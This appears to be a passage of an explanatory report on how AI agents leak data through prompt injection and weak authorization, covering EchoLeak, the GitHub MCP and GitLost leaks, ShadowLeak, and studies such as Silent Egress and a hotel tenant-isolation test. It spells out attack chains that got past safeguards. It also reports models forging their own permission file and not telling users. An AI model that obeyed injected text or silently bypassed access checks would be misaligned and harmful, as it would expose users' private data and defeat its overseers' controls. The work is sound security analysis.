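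These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and their search against the filters could see each filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not measure how much effort it would take. But the human results make the findings harder to dismiss on those grounds. Participants had limited information, yet collectively they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

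The study does not show that training must fail. Nasr and colleagues note that training image-recognition models on a fixed collection of attacks also gave disappointing results. Those models became meaningfully resistant only when researchers generated new attacks against the current version of the model during training, and even then only to the kinds of attack used.

### Injection rates in newer models

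Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic has given the most detail. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article by The Decoder, and two VentureBeat reports give the following results for Anthropic's models. The security firm Gray Swan supplied several of the tests.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
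|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent that operates a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| | Agent in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding agent, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |

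A single attack success rate for a model can hide large differences between environments. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen without safeguards (additional protections around the model), attacks eventually succeeded in more than three-quarters of cases.

Over the summer, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, The Decoder reported. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had rates of 2.6% and 2.8%. Greater general ability does not explain Opus 5's lead, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark. If the benchmark had not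 changed, Mythos 5.1's rate was below 2.0%.

The biggest change was in web browsing, where an agent reads pages written by strangers. Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of its training. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31% before safeguards engaged. For Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Some of that improvement may be due to safeguards, since The Decoder was describing the model's performance in Anthropic's own software.

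OpenAI measures direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, separately from indirect injection. In October 2026 the company reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), or about one failure in 10,000 compared with one in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that an earlier model also failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI's rates can't be compared with Anthropic's because the tests differ too much.

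Shared tests would help. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors came from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

### What a low rate is worth

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

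1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent. Some attacks or situations were much easier than others, and where the model had resisted many times, it was likely to resist again. Repeated attempts therefore still help an attacker considerably, but less than the formula suggests.

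By the same rough calculation, Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts would rise to about 13% after 100 if the attempts were independent. The true figure should be lower if the successes are concentrated in a few easy cases, as they seem to have been for Opus 4.5. It could be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

Finding no successful attacks in 129 browsing scenarios also doesn't show that such attacks never work. If they could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a sample of that size would still contain no successes about one time in 20. The result is strong evidence that those attackers found browsing attacks difficult, but it doesn't establish that the next attacker will. More generally, Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

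The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the system. TLS limited padding-oracle attacks by closing the connection after a wrong guess, and a company can similarly block a sender or suspend an agent after suspicious behavior. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an attack. But an attacker who can buy access to the same model may practise on a private account, outside the victim's logs, so the victim might see only the version that works.

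An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who targets 10,000 assistants can expect about ten successes. The actual number could be far higher, because many of those assistants may run on the same model, and a message that reliably defeats one may defeat most of the others. This weakens the comparison with human staff, since a forged letter has to fool each employee separately.

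The harm a failure does matters as much as how often it happens. A 2% chance of a distorted summary may be acceptable in an assistant that can only show text to its user, but it is much harder to accept in an agent that can send contracts or make payments.

The rates for indirect injection don't apply to the salary request, because no outsider is involved and the agent does exactly what its user asked. If the salaries' only protection is the developer's instruction to withhold them, the closest measure is the rate for direct injection. GPT-6 Sol's one failure in 10,000 is impressive for a model, but a database that checked the employee's permissions would refuse every time, however the employee phrased the request.

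## What happens when the assistant has more access than the person asking?

Many workplace assistants reach company data through a shared service credential, one account that the software uses for every employee. The account needs enough access for the most sensitive task any user might give the assistant. If human resources uses the assistant to prepare pay reviews, the account must be able to read salaries, and it can still read them when a trainee logs in. The credential thus gives the assistant ambient authority. If nothing else in the system checks who is asking, the model has to decide what each person may see.

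### One request, two checks

Suppose a trainee asks for everyone's salary, as the employee did in Siu and colleagues' example. The model responds with a tool call to read the salary table. In one kind of system, the software sends this call to the database under the assistant's service account, and the database checks that account. In Gallo's notation, it tests whether

(read, salaries) ∈ Priv(*D*)

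where *D* is the assistant. This is true whoever is asking, so the database returns the table to the trainee as readily as to the head of human resources. Only a sentence in the model's instructions, telling it to withhold salaries from most staff, protects them. The database log also shows the same account for every query, so the company cannot tell from it who asked.

A better system takes the employee's identity from the login session and tests whether

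(read, salaries) ∈ Priv(*U*)

where *U* is the employee. The trainee lacks this privilege, so the database refuses. The model receives an error message and has no salaries in its context window to reveal. The head of human resources can make the identical call and get the table. Both systems can use the same model, tool and instructions. But the identity has to come from the session. If the model fills in the name of the person asking, the trainee can simply claim to be someone else.

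Checking only what the employee may read directly can be too strict. A trainee preparing a budget may need a department's average salary but have no right to see individual salaries. The company could offer a tool that calculates the average under the assistant's account and returns nothing else, with a rule about who may use it and for which departments. A department of two would need an exception, since either member could work out the other's pay from the average. Enforcing the rule requires per-call authorization, a check made outside the model that the principal (here, the trainee) may take this action with these values.

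The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show why instructions are a poor substitute for an access check. Patients log in and ask about their records, which the model fetches by passing a patient number to a tool. The tool doesn't check that the number belongs to the logged-in patient. When a patient asked for the records under another patient's number, the assistant returned them. Quarkslab then added an instruction that limited the model to the current patient. The same request now failed, but an instruction hidden in a document made the assistant return the other patient's records again.

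Quarkslab offered two repairs to the tool. It can compare the requested number with the patient in the session, or it can take no patient number and always fetch the logged-in patient's records. With the tool repaired, the hidden instruction failed even when Quarkslab restored the original weak instructions. Quarkslab deliberately made the application vulnerable and used a small model from 2024, so the demonstration doesn't show how often real products fail.

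### Meta's account recovery

Account recovery is a difficult case because the person asking claims to own an account but cannot log in to prove it, while the support system needs permission to reset anyone's password. In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could act on some requests, including password resets (Meta, 2026). Meta also began offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

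If an account recovery system sends reset links only to the e-mail address the owner registered, an impostor gains nothing by requesting one. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that Instagram's recovery system did not properly check that the address a person gave matched the one on the account. It therefore sent reset links to people who did not own the accounts. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

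The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. The true number may be lower, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, because Meta's count may include accounts that their rightful owners had accessed. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images.

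Meta's system was a confused deputy by Gallo's definition, because the impostor chose the account and had no right to bring about the reset. The AI itself may not have been at fault. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, are vulnerable to persuasion and trickery, but Meta said in its letter that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI, but its planned repair fits this explanation because it concerned the address check, not the model. If Meta is right, nobody had to persuade the model of anything. Comparing two e-mail addresses would have stopped all the impostors, while a more cautious model might have stopped some of them.

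Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks. It also cancelled the outstanding reset links and made users of the affected accounts prove their identity again. In the letter, Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### Exposing a tool does not authorize a call

Developers often connect models to tools with a framework, a ready-made library that gives the model a list of tools, reads its tool calls and runs the matching functions. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of two frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. None of the three had, by default, a fixed check that compares the values in each tool call with a policy before the tool runs and blocks any call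 that violates it.

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let developers choose which tools to expose to the model. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", but it is much looser than Hardy's capabilities, because a model with a refund tool can propose a refund of any amount to any account. LangChain usually checks that the model's values have the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then runs it with the model's values. Stripe's toolkit limits the kinds of action available and what its key can access, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

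Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that would redirect a mock merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

Mellafe Zuvic presents these as design choices that leave authorization to the developer, not as vulnerabilities. He audited particular versions of the code and could not see whether Stripe's remote servers make further checks. The makers of a general framework also can't know whom a particular shop may refund. But they could make the framework block any tool that moves money or sends data until the developer supplies a rule for it.

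The missing check matters more if models often attempt actions they should not. A companion benchmark tested 27 models with outside text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which Mellafe Zuvic considers suited to high-volume work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagships. The tests ran in a closed environment where no attempt could do harm.

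Models within each group varied widely. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some flagships also had high rates. The comparison of the two groups has no confidence interval, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A company that switches to a cheaper model could still see many more unauthorized attempts, even if it changes nothing else. The wording of the request also made a large difference in a separate test, where Mistral Large attempted the unauthorized action 2.7% of the time when the request was crude and 45.9% when it seemed to serve the task.

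### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and contains no model itself. It applies these rules to each tool call:

1. **Scope.** The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Any restricted value, such as a destination account, must be on the tool's list of approved values.
3. **Money.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the tool's ceiling.
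4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the surrounding software must supply a key that identifies the action, which helps prevent the same payment from going out twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate blocks any call that fails a check or causes an error.

The policy must come from a source that the model cannot influence, even indirectly. If the model could add accounts to the approved list, text that corrupted a tool call could corrupt the list too.

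In tests with mock payments, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. The model GLM-5.2 then made 40 attempts to get past it, using the reasons for earlier refusals to improve. ScopeGate blocked all 29 attempts that contained an unauthorized action. Nine others were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless and went through. In a further test, a payment agent built on Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked each one.

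The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which blocked a payment if its amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special value called NaN, for "not a number", which never counts as greater than anything, so that version let it through. The repaired version allows an amount *a* only if it is finite and

0 ≤ *a* ≤ ceiling

which is false for NaN. A rule that lists what to allow is safer here than one that lists what to block, for much the same reason that Hardy could not protect Tymshare's files by banning the name BILL.

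ScopeGate also blocked none of ten legitimate calls, but that sample is too small to rule out frequent wrong refusals. A shop with thousands of customers would have to keep its approved lists up to date. ScopeGate controls only tool calls, so it does not stop a model from revealing something already in its context window.

ScopeGate's published procedure attaches the approved values to each tool and reads only the idempotency key from the session. To answer the salary request differently for the trainee and the head of human resources, the operator would have to load a separate policy for each of them at login. Otherwise, ScopeGate would check only what the assistant may do, and the trainee would get the salaries.

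### Taking the customer's identity out of the tool call

ScopeGate lets the model propose a value and then checks it. Quarkslab's second repair removed the value, and *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a commercial property-management system for hotels. The hotels share one database, and each is a tenant, a customer whose data the system must keep separate from the others' data.

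The usual method is for a program to name the tenant it wants and for the service to check that the user has access to it. Baig and colleagues argue that this is safe only as long as the program's code determines which tenant it names. When a model fills in the name, anything in its context window can influence the choice. Let *E*(*p*) be the set of hotels that principal *p* may access, and let Rows(*t*) be the data of hotel *t*. A misdirected model can then reach

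Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), for all *t* ∈ *E*(*p*)

This is a small amount of data for a receptionist at one hotel, but a lot for a manager of a whole chain.

In the new design, no tool that fetches data takes the hotel as an argument. The server reads the user's permitted hotels from a login token signed by the identity provider (the service that manages user accounts) and ignores any other claim of identity in the request. Like Hardy's capability, the token both identifies the hotels and grants access to them. A layer below the tools then restricts every database query to those hotels, and a single output function masks contact details and reduces birth dates to the year.

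The restriction must cover every table that a query uses. A query may be restricted to one hotel's reservations but still look up the guests in a register that several hotels share. In one such link in the system, 15.72% of rows led to another hotel's record, and all of those records that the team inspected contained a name and telephone number.

### Testing the design

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations, using three versions of a reservations tool. The user had access to three hotels but was working on only one. The first version let the model name a hotel and checked it against the user's access. The second had no hotel argument. The third was the same as the first but added an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. The table shows the results when the user made an ordinary-sounding request to compare the current hotel's figures with another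 hotel's.

| Version of the tool | Trials | Trials with an observed attempt | Trials that returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the hotel, server checks access | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12, none through the tool |
| Model names the hotel, with an added instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, every attempt succeeded because the user did have access to the other hotel. In the 15 trials without an attempt, GPT-5.6 models declined the request.

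Claude returned the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without the added instruction and in none of the 18 trials with it. The other 15 trials of the instruction used GPT-5.6, which had declined even without it, so they provide little evidence of whether the instruction works. The team did not test the instruction on Gemini or the older GPT model, both of which had followed many injected commands in other trials.

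When the tool had no hotel argument, no model got another hotel's data through it. In 12 trials, however, the model bypassed the tool by altering the file that stored the user's permitted hotel or making a new one. The file was unprotected, and the models in these trials could run commands on the computer. Eleven of the trials used Gemini and one used the older GPT model, and neither model told the user what it had done. The team's first detector caught only five of the 12, because it looked for unfamiliar files and missed changes to the original.

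Access to a command line did not always lead a model to forge its permissions. In a controlled comparison, Claude never did so in 15 trials with a command line or in 15 without one. But a company cannot count on its next model behaving the same way, so the permissions need protection. The live system keeps them in the signed token, which a model can't alter without the identity provider's private key. The server rejected all seven kinds of missing, forged or altered credential that the team tried.

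### What tenant isolation leaves unprotected

The design's formal guarantee is weaker than the experiment might suggest. It is only that a session will never return data from outside *E*(*p*). The 26 disclosures in the first version did not violate it, because all three hotels were in *E*(*p*). Removing the argument helped because the test also limited each session to one hotel. The design gives managers who work with several hotels a separate tool for switching between them. The server checks that the manager has access to the selected hotel, but the model can again pick the wrong one.

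Tenant isolation also does little for the salary request, because the trainee and the head of human resources belong to the same tenant, their employer. Baig and colleagues' system checks a user's role before running a sensitive tool. Such a check could block the trainee from using a salary tool entirely, but it is too coarse to limit the trainee to one row of the table.

In the live system, the filter runs in one module of the application, whose database account can still read every hotel's data, so any code that bypasses the module bypasses the protection. A stronger version puts the filter in the database itself, which then rejects queries that would bypass it. The team tested this only on a local copy, because changing the live database required approval. The stronger version's form of query was also faster, taking about 1.5 seconds for a user with 20 hotels, compared with 10.1 seconds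 for the live system's form, which was slowed by a missing index.

Applications often reuse database connections to save time, but if a connection still carries the previous user's permissions, the next user can receive that person's data even though every query is correct. The team avoided this by opening a new connection for each request, which added about 0.6 seconds over their network.

### When employees already have too much access

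Now suppose the company checks the employee's permission on every call, but someone once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff. When the trainee asks about salaries, the assistant finds the spreadsheet, and the check passes because the trainee has access to it. The assistant is not a confused deputy by Gallo's definition. The folder's permissions were wrong before the company installed the assistant, but the trainee might never have found the file without the assistant.

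Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts are concerned about how much they can see.

Companies can also block the assistant from sensitive material, no matter who is asking. In 2025, Microsoft announced a control to stop Copilot's chat from processing e-mails with certain sensitivity labels, such as "confidential". This control partly failed in early 2026. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January.

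Microsoft said, in a statement printed in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorized to see. This is plausible, since the users had written the affected messages themselves. Checking the employee's permission could not have prevented the fault, because the employee was entitled to read the messages. The fault bypassed the employer's separate decision to keep them out of Copilot. Microsoft's engineers began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but it had not reached every customer by 19 February. Microsoft later said it had deployed an update to enterprise customers worldwide.

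Office365ITPros still recommends the label control and a setting that hides whole document sites from Copilot. Either could keep the salary spreadsheet from the assistant, but the trainee could still open it directly until someone corrected the folder's permissions.

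## How can a stranger's text make an assistant send out private data?

Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped the office assistant from sending the contract to a stranger, because the employee was allowed both to read it and to send mail. The harm came from combining permissions that were legitimate on their own.

### Three conditions for exfiltration

An attacker can get private data out of an agent when three conditions hold together, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. (Simon Willison, a programmer, also coined the term "prompt injection".) The conditions are:

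1. The agent has access to private data.
2. Untrusted content can reach the model, meaning text or images that an attacker controls.
3. The agent can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data.

Exfiltration requires access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out, so removing any one prevents it. An agent with no private data can send the attacker only what the attacker could have found anyway. An agent that reads only its own principals' text never receives the attacker's instruction. An agent with no outward channel can't send the data out, but it may still follow the instruction and do other harm, such as misleading its user or deleting files.

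These conditions resemble the three conditions for a decryption oracle, except that access to private data replaces access to the key. But a padding oracle answers each query with only a yes or no, while an agent can send a whole document at once.

Assistants often need both private data and untrusted content. A mail assistant, for example, has to read the user's mail to be of much use, and much of that mail comes from strangers. Vendors have therefore usually blocked the channel through which data could be sent out. Willison listed 17 reported cases, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, and wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly in this way. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon stopped its Q for Business assistant from displaying links. In August 2025, GitHub fixed a flaw in its Copilot Chat assistant by no longer displaying images, according to the security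 site BeyondMachines.

Links and images can send data out because their web addresses can carry it to whoever runs the server, as the image addresses in EFAIL did.

A vendor can close such channels only in its own product. Users who connect tools from several vendors may combine the three conditions themselves, and Willison points out that the vendors then cannot protect them.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single e-mail. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case in *EchoLeak* from public material, without repeating the attack. By their account, the attack got past three safeguards and crossed one boundary that had no safeguard.

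The e-mail arrived in an employee's ordinary inbox, which outsiders can reach even though they can't query the company's Copilot. Microsoft's classifier scanned incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers evaded it by wording the message as normal business correspondence.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could. To answer a question, it retrieved relevant mail and documents and added them to the model's context window. When the employee later asked about an internal matter, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's e-mail along with the company's own documents. Nothing in the context window separated the e-mail from the documents, so the e-mail could influence what the model did with them.

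The private data left in the address of an outside image, which the model included in its chat response. Microsoft's software removed outside links from responses, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser then tried to load the image without the employee clicking anything.

The remaining safeguard was the content security policy on Copilot's page, which lists the addresses from which a browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, because it used its place on the list on behalf of a server that was not listed.

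Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) says the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The vulnerability database GCVE classes it as a flaw in a purely hosted service, so customers had no software to update. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

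The advisory's one-sentence description does not explain the repair, but Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now removes certain links and images from outside content. They also mention reports of new options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Excluding those messages removes the untrusted content, but Copilot may then miss information the employee needs.

Reddy and Gujral make conflicting claims about how well such a separation would work. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But in their theoretical table of defences, they predict that an internal-only default would not stop the leak. Willison's conditions support the first claim, since an e-mail that never enters the context window can't redirect the model. For the table, Reddy and Gujral may have assumed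 a weaker rule that lets users include outside mail on request.

Copilot had similar flaws before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* describes one from February 2024 that also began with an e-mail but required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) describes another command-injection flaw in almost the same words used for EchoLeak.

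### One account for public and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak that, unlike EchoLeak, didn't depend on gaps in a link filter and a list of addresses. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Agents can work with them through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The server uses the access of the user's own account, as heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so one connection can cover both public and private repositories.

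Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. In a demonstration, the security company Invariant Labs filed one containing injected instructions. The repository's owner then asked an agent, Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, collected information from the owner's private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

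GitHub's server worked as intended throughout. If *U* is the owner, the two important permissions were

(read, private repository) ∈ Priv(*U*) and (write, public repository) ∈ Priv(*U*)

Both statements are true, so the check that kept the salary table from the trainee would have let both calls through. By Gallo's definition, the agent was a confused deputy for the stranger, who had no right to read the private repository. But the calls reached GitHub under the owner's account, and nothing in them showed that a stranger's text had caused them. The agent broke the rule that private information must not end up in a public place, and a system that judges each call separately can't enforce rules about the flow of data.

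Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem with server patches alone. It recommended software that looks at the sequence of calls and limits each session to one repository. If repo(*i*) is the repository named in call *i*, the software requires

repo(*i*) = repo(*j*) for all calls *i* and *j* in a session

A session on the public repository then can't reach the private ones. A session on a private repository can read that repository's data, but strangers can't file issues there or read what the agent writes. Baig and colleagues got a similar benefit from limiting a session to one hotel. The rule is inconvenient for a developer who wants an agent to update a public library together with the private program that uses it. Invariant Labs had an interest in recommending the rule, because the company makes software that enforces such rules.

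Claude Desktop asks by default for approval of each tool call, so the owner had a chance to stop the leak. But the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

In August 2025, GitHub added a partial protection to the MCP server it hosts. The server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access credentials, and by default blocks calls that contain them. GitHub (2025) acknowledged that this "won't stop non-secret data leaks". The scan could catch a password in a pull request, but not the owner's salary or travel plans.

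### The disclosures of July 2026

Just over a year after the Invariant Labs report, Noma Security disclosed a similar leak, which it named GitLost, in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. This feature lets a team describe a task in ordinary language for an agent to perform in response to events in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma examined. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its text and replied in a public comment. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, so it met all three of Willison's conditions.

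In Noma's test, an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive led the agent to publish a file from a private repository. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got past them. The attacker needed only to file an issue and wait, whereas in the earlier case the owner had to start the agent and, by default, approve its actions.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats GitLost as a security defect in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. Both views have some merit. A workflow with access only to its own public repository would have had nothing private to publish, so an organisation can protect itself by granting less access. But GitHub built the feature and could block,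 or at least warn about, a workflow that reads strangers' issues and private code and also posts publicly.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitLost had no code fix and that GitHub had not added a documentation warning that Noma proposed. Noma advises organisations to address all three conditions by keeping issue text from serving as instructions, limiting which repositories an agent can read and restricting what it can post in public. The limits on reading and posting are more dependable because software outside the model can enforce them.

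Another case that month involved Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. An attacker with access to one project could hide text in a pull request's description. A reviewer would not see the text, but the reviewer's agent would read it and would have the reviewer's permissions for other projects. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* recommends limiting access to what the task requires and monitoring what agents do.

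Browser agents meet the three conditions almost by design, because a browser is logged in to the user's accounts, opens strangers' pages and sends requests to outside servers. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and could trick four into handing over personal data.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that four disclosures from July 2026 share one flaw, but one of the four did not depend on a model's inability to separate instructions from data. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether the click was real, so another extension in the same browser could forge one and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome was a confused deputy,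 but the attack did not require a stranger's text to fool the model, and an ordinary check on the click's origin could fix the flaw. By default, the user still had to approve the forged task. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no patch as of 14 July.

### Why the visible reply can look harmless

A company that inspects only what its assistant tells employees can miss leaks, because the visible reply is only part of what the assistant produces. In EchoLeak, the private data was in the address of an image, and the employee would have seen at most a broken picture. In the GitHub case, it was in a pull request. An agent can also send data out with a tool call and then give the user a good answer to their question.

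A company may not detect this kind of leak by monitoring its own computers, either. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search the web and read a connected Gmail account. An e-mail with hidden text led the agent to find private information in the inbox and include it in a web request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the provider's servers, so it could be missing from the records of both the user's browser and the employer's security software. Only the provider was well placed to notice or block it. The researchers reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The disclosure was not evidence that real users had been attacked.

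### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay measured how often data leaves without a trace in the reply. They built a test agent on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and ran everything on local machines. In each run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The software fetched the page and added its text to the context window, which also contained made-up private data. The page included an instruction to send that data to a server the researchers controlled. They counted a leak when a request carrying data reached the server, whatever the reply looked like.

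The team tested 16 settings, which differed in where the instruction appeared on the page, how the agent reached the page and whether the data left in one request or several. They ran each setting 30 times. Data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and the rate in individual settings ranged from 60% to 100%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply contained no sign of the leak. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, which is good evidence that the injected instructions caused the requests.

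The 88.1% comes from a test that deliberately favoured the attacker, so it is not an estimate for commercial assistants. The researchers placed the private data directly in the context window and gave the model minimal instructions. They suggest that larger models could be even more vulnerable, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. The falling injection rates of recent Claude models suggest the opposite, although those tests used different attacks and environments. The finding about replies probably applies more widely, since any agent that can make a web request can write an ordinary summary afterwards.

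Lan and colleagues then compared defences in a setting where the unprotected agent leaked data every time. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 20 | 20 |
| Labels around outside text | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction and labels | 17 | 17 |
| List of approved addresses | 30 | 0 |
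| Rules against suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The instruction prevented a third of the leaks. Labels alone had no effect, and adding them to the instruction made only a small difference that could be due to chance. Both methods rely on the model to treat outside text differently, which this small model often did not do.

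The list of approved addresses gave the clearest result. The model attempted the leak in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every attempt. The rules against suspicious addresses also blocked every attempt in their test, but that test was easy because one of the words they searched for appeared in the researchers' server addresses.

The two filters that inspected the contents of requests are harder to judge. The model made no attempts while the filter for random-looking values was active, so that filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values when monitored, but they do not explain how it could have known about the filter.

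Filters of this kind may also miss data that an agent spreads over several requests, if they examine each request separately. The paper reports leaks in 26.3% of runs when counting only the first request and in 15.8% when counting the first three, which is an error because counting more requests can't lower the share. The team did not test its filters against data sent in several parts.

A list of approved addresses is only as safe as the services on it. In this experiment, the attacker's address was not on the list, but in EchoLeak an approved service forwarded the request. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can also use legitimate websites they have taken over. A short list may suit an assistant that works only with a company's own systems, but it would severely limit an agent that has to browse the open web. Asking the user to approve every request would remove much of the benefit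 of an agent, and users often can't tell whether a request is legitimate. Lan and colleagues therefore propose an information-flow defence, in which the system tracks outside text and stops, or asks about, any network request that text has influenced.

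## How does authority get lost between connected services?

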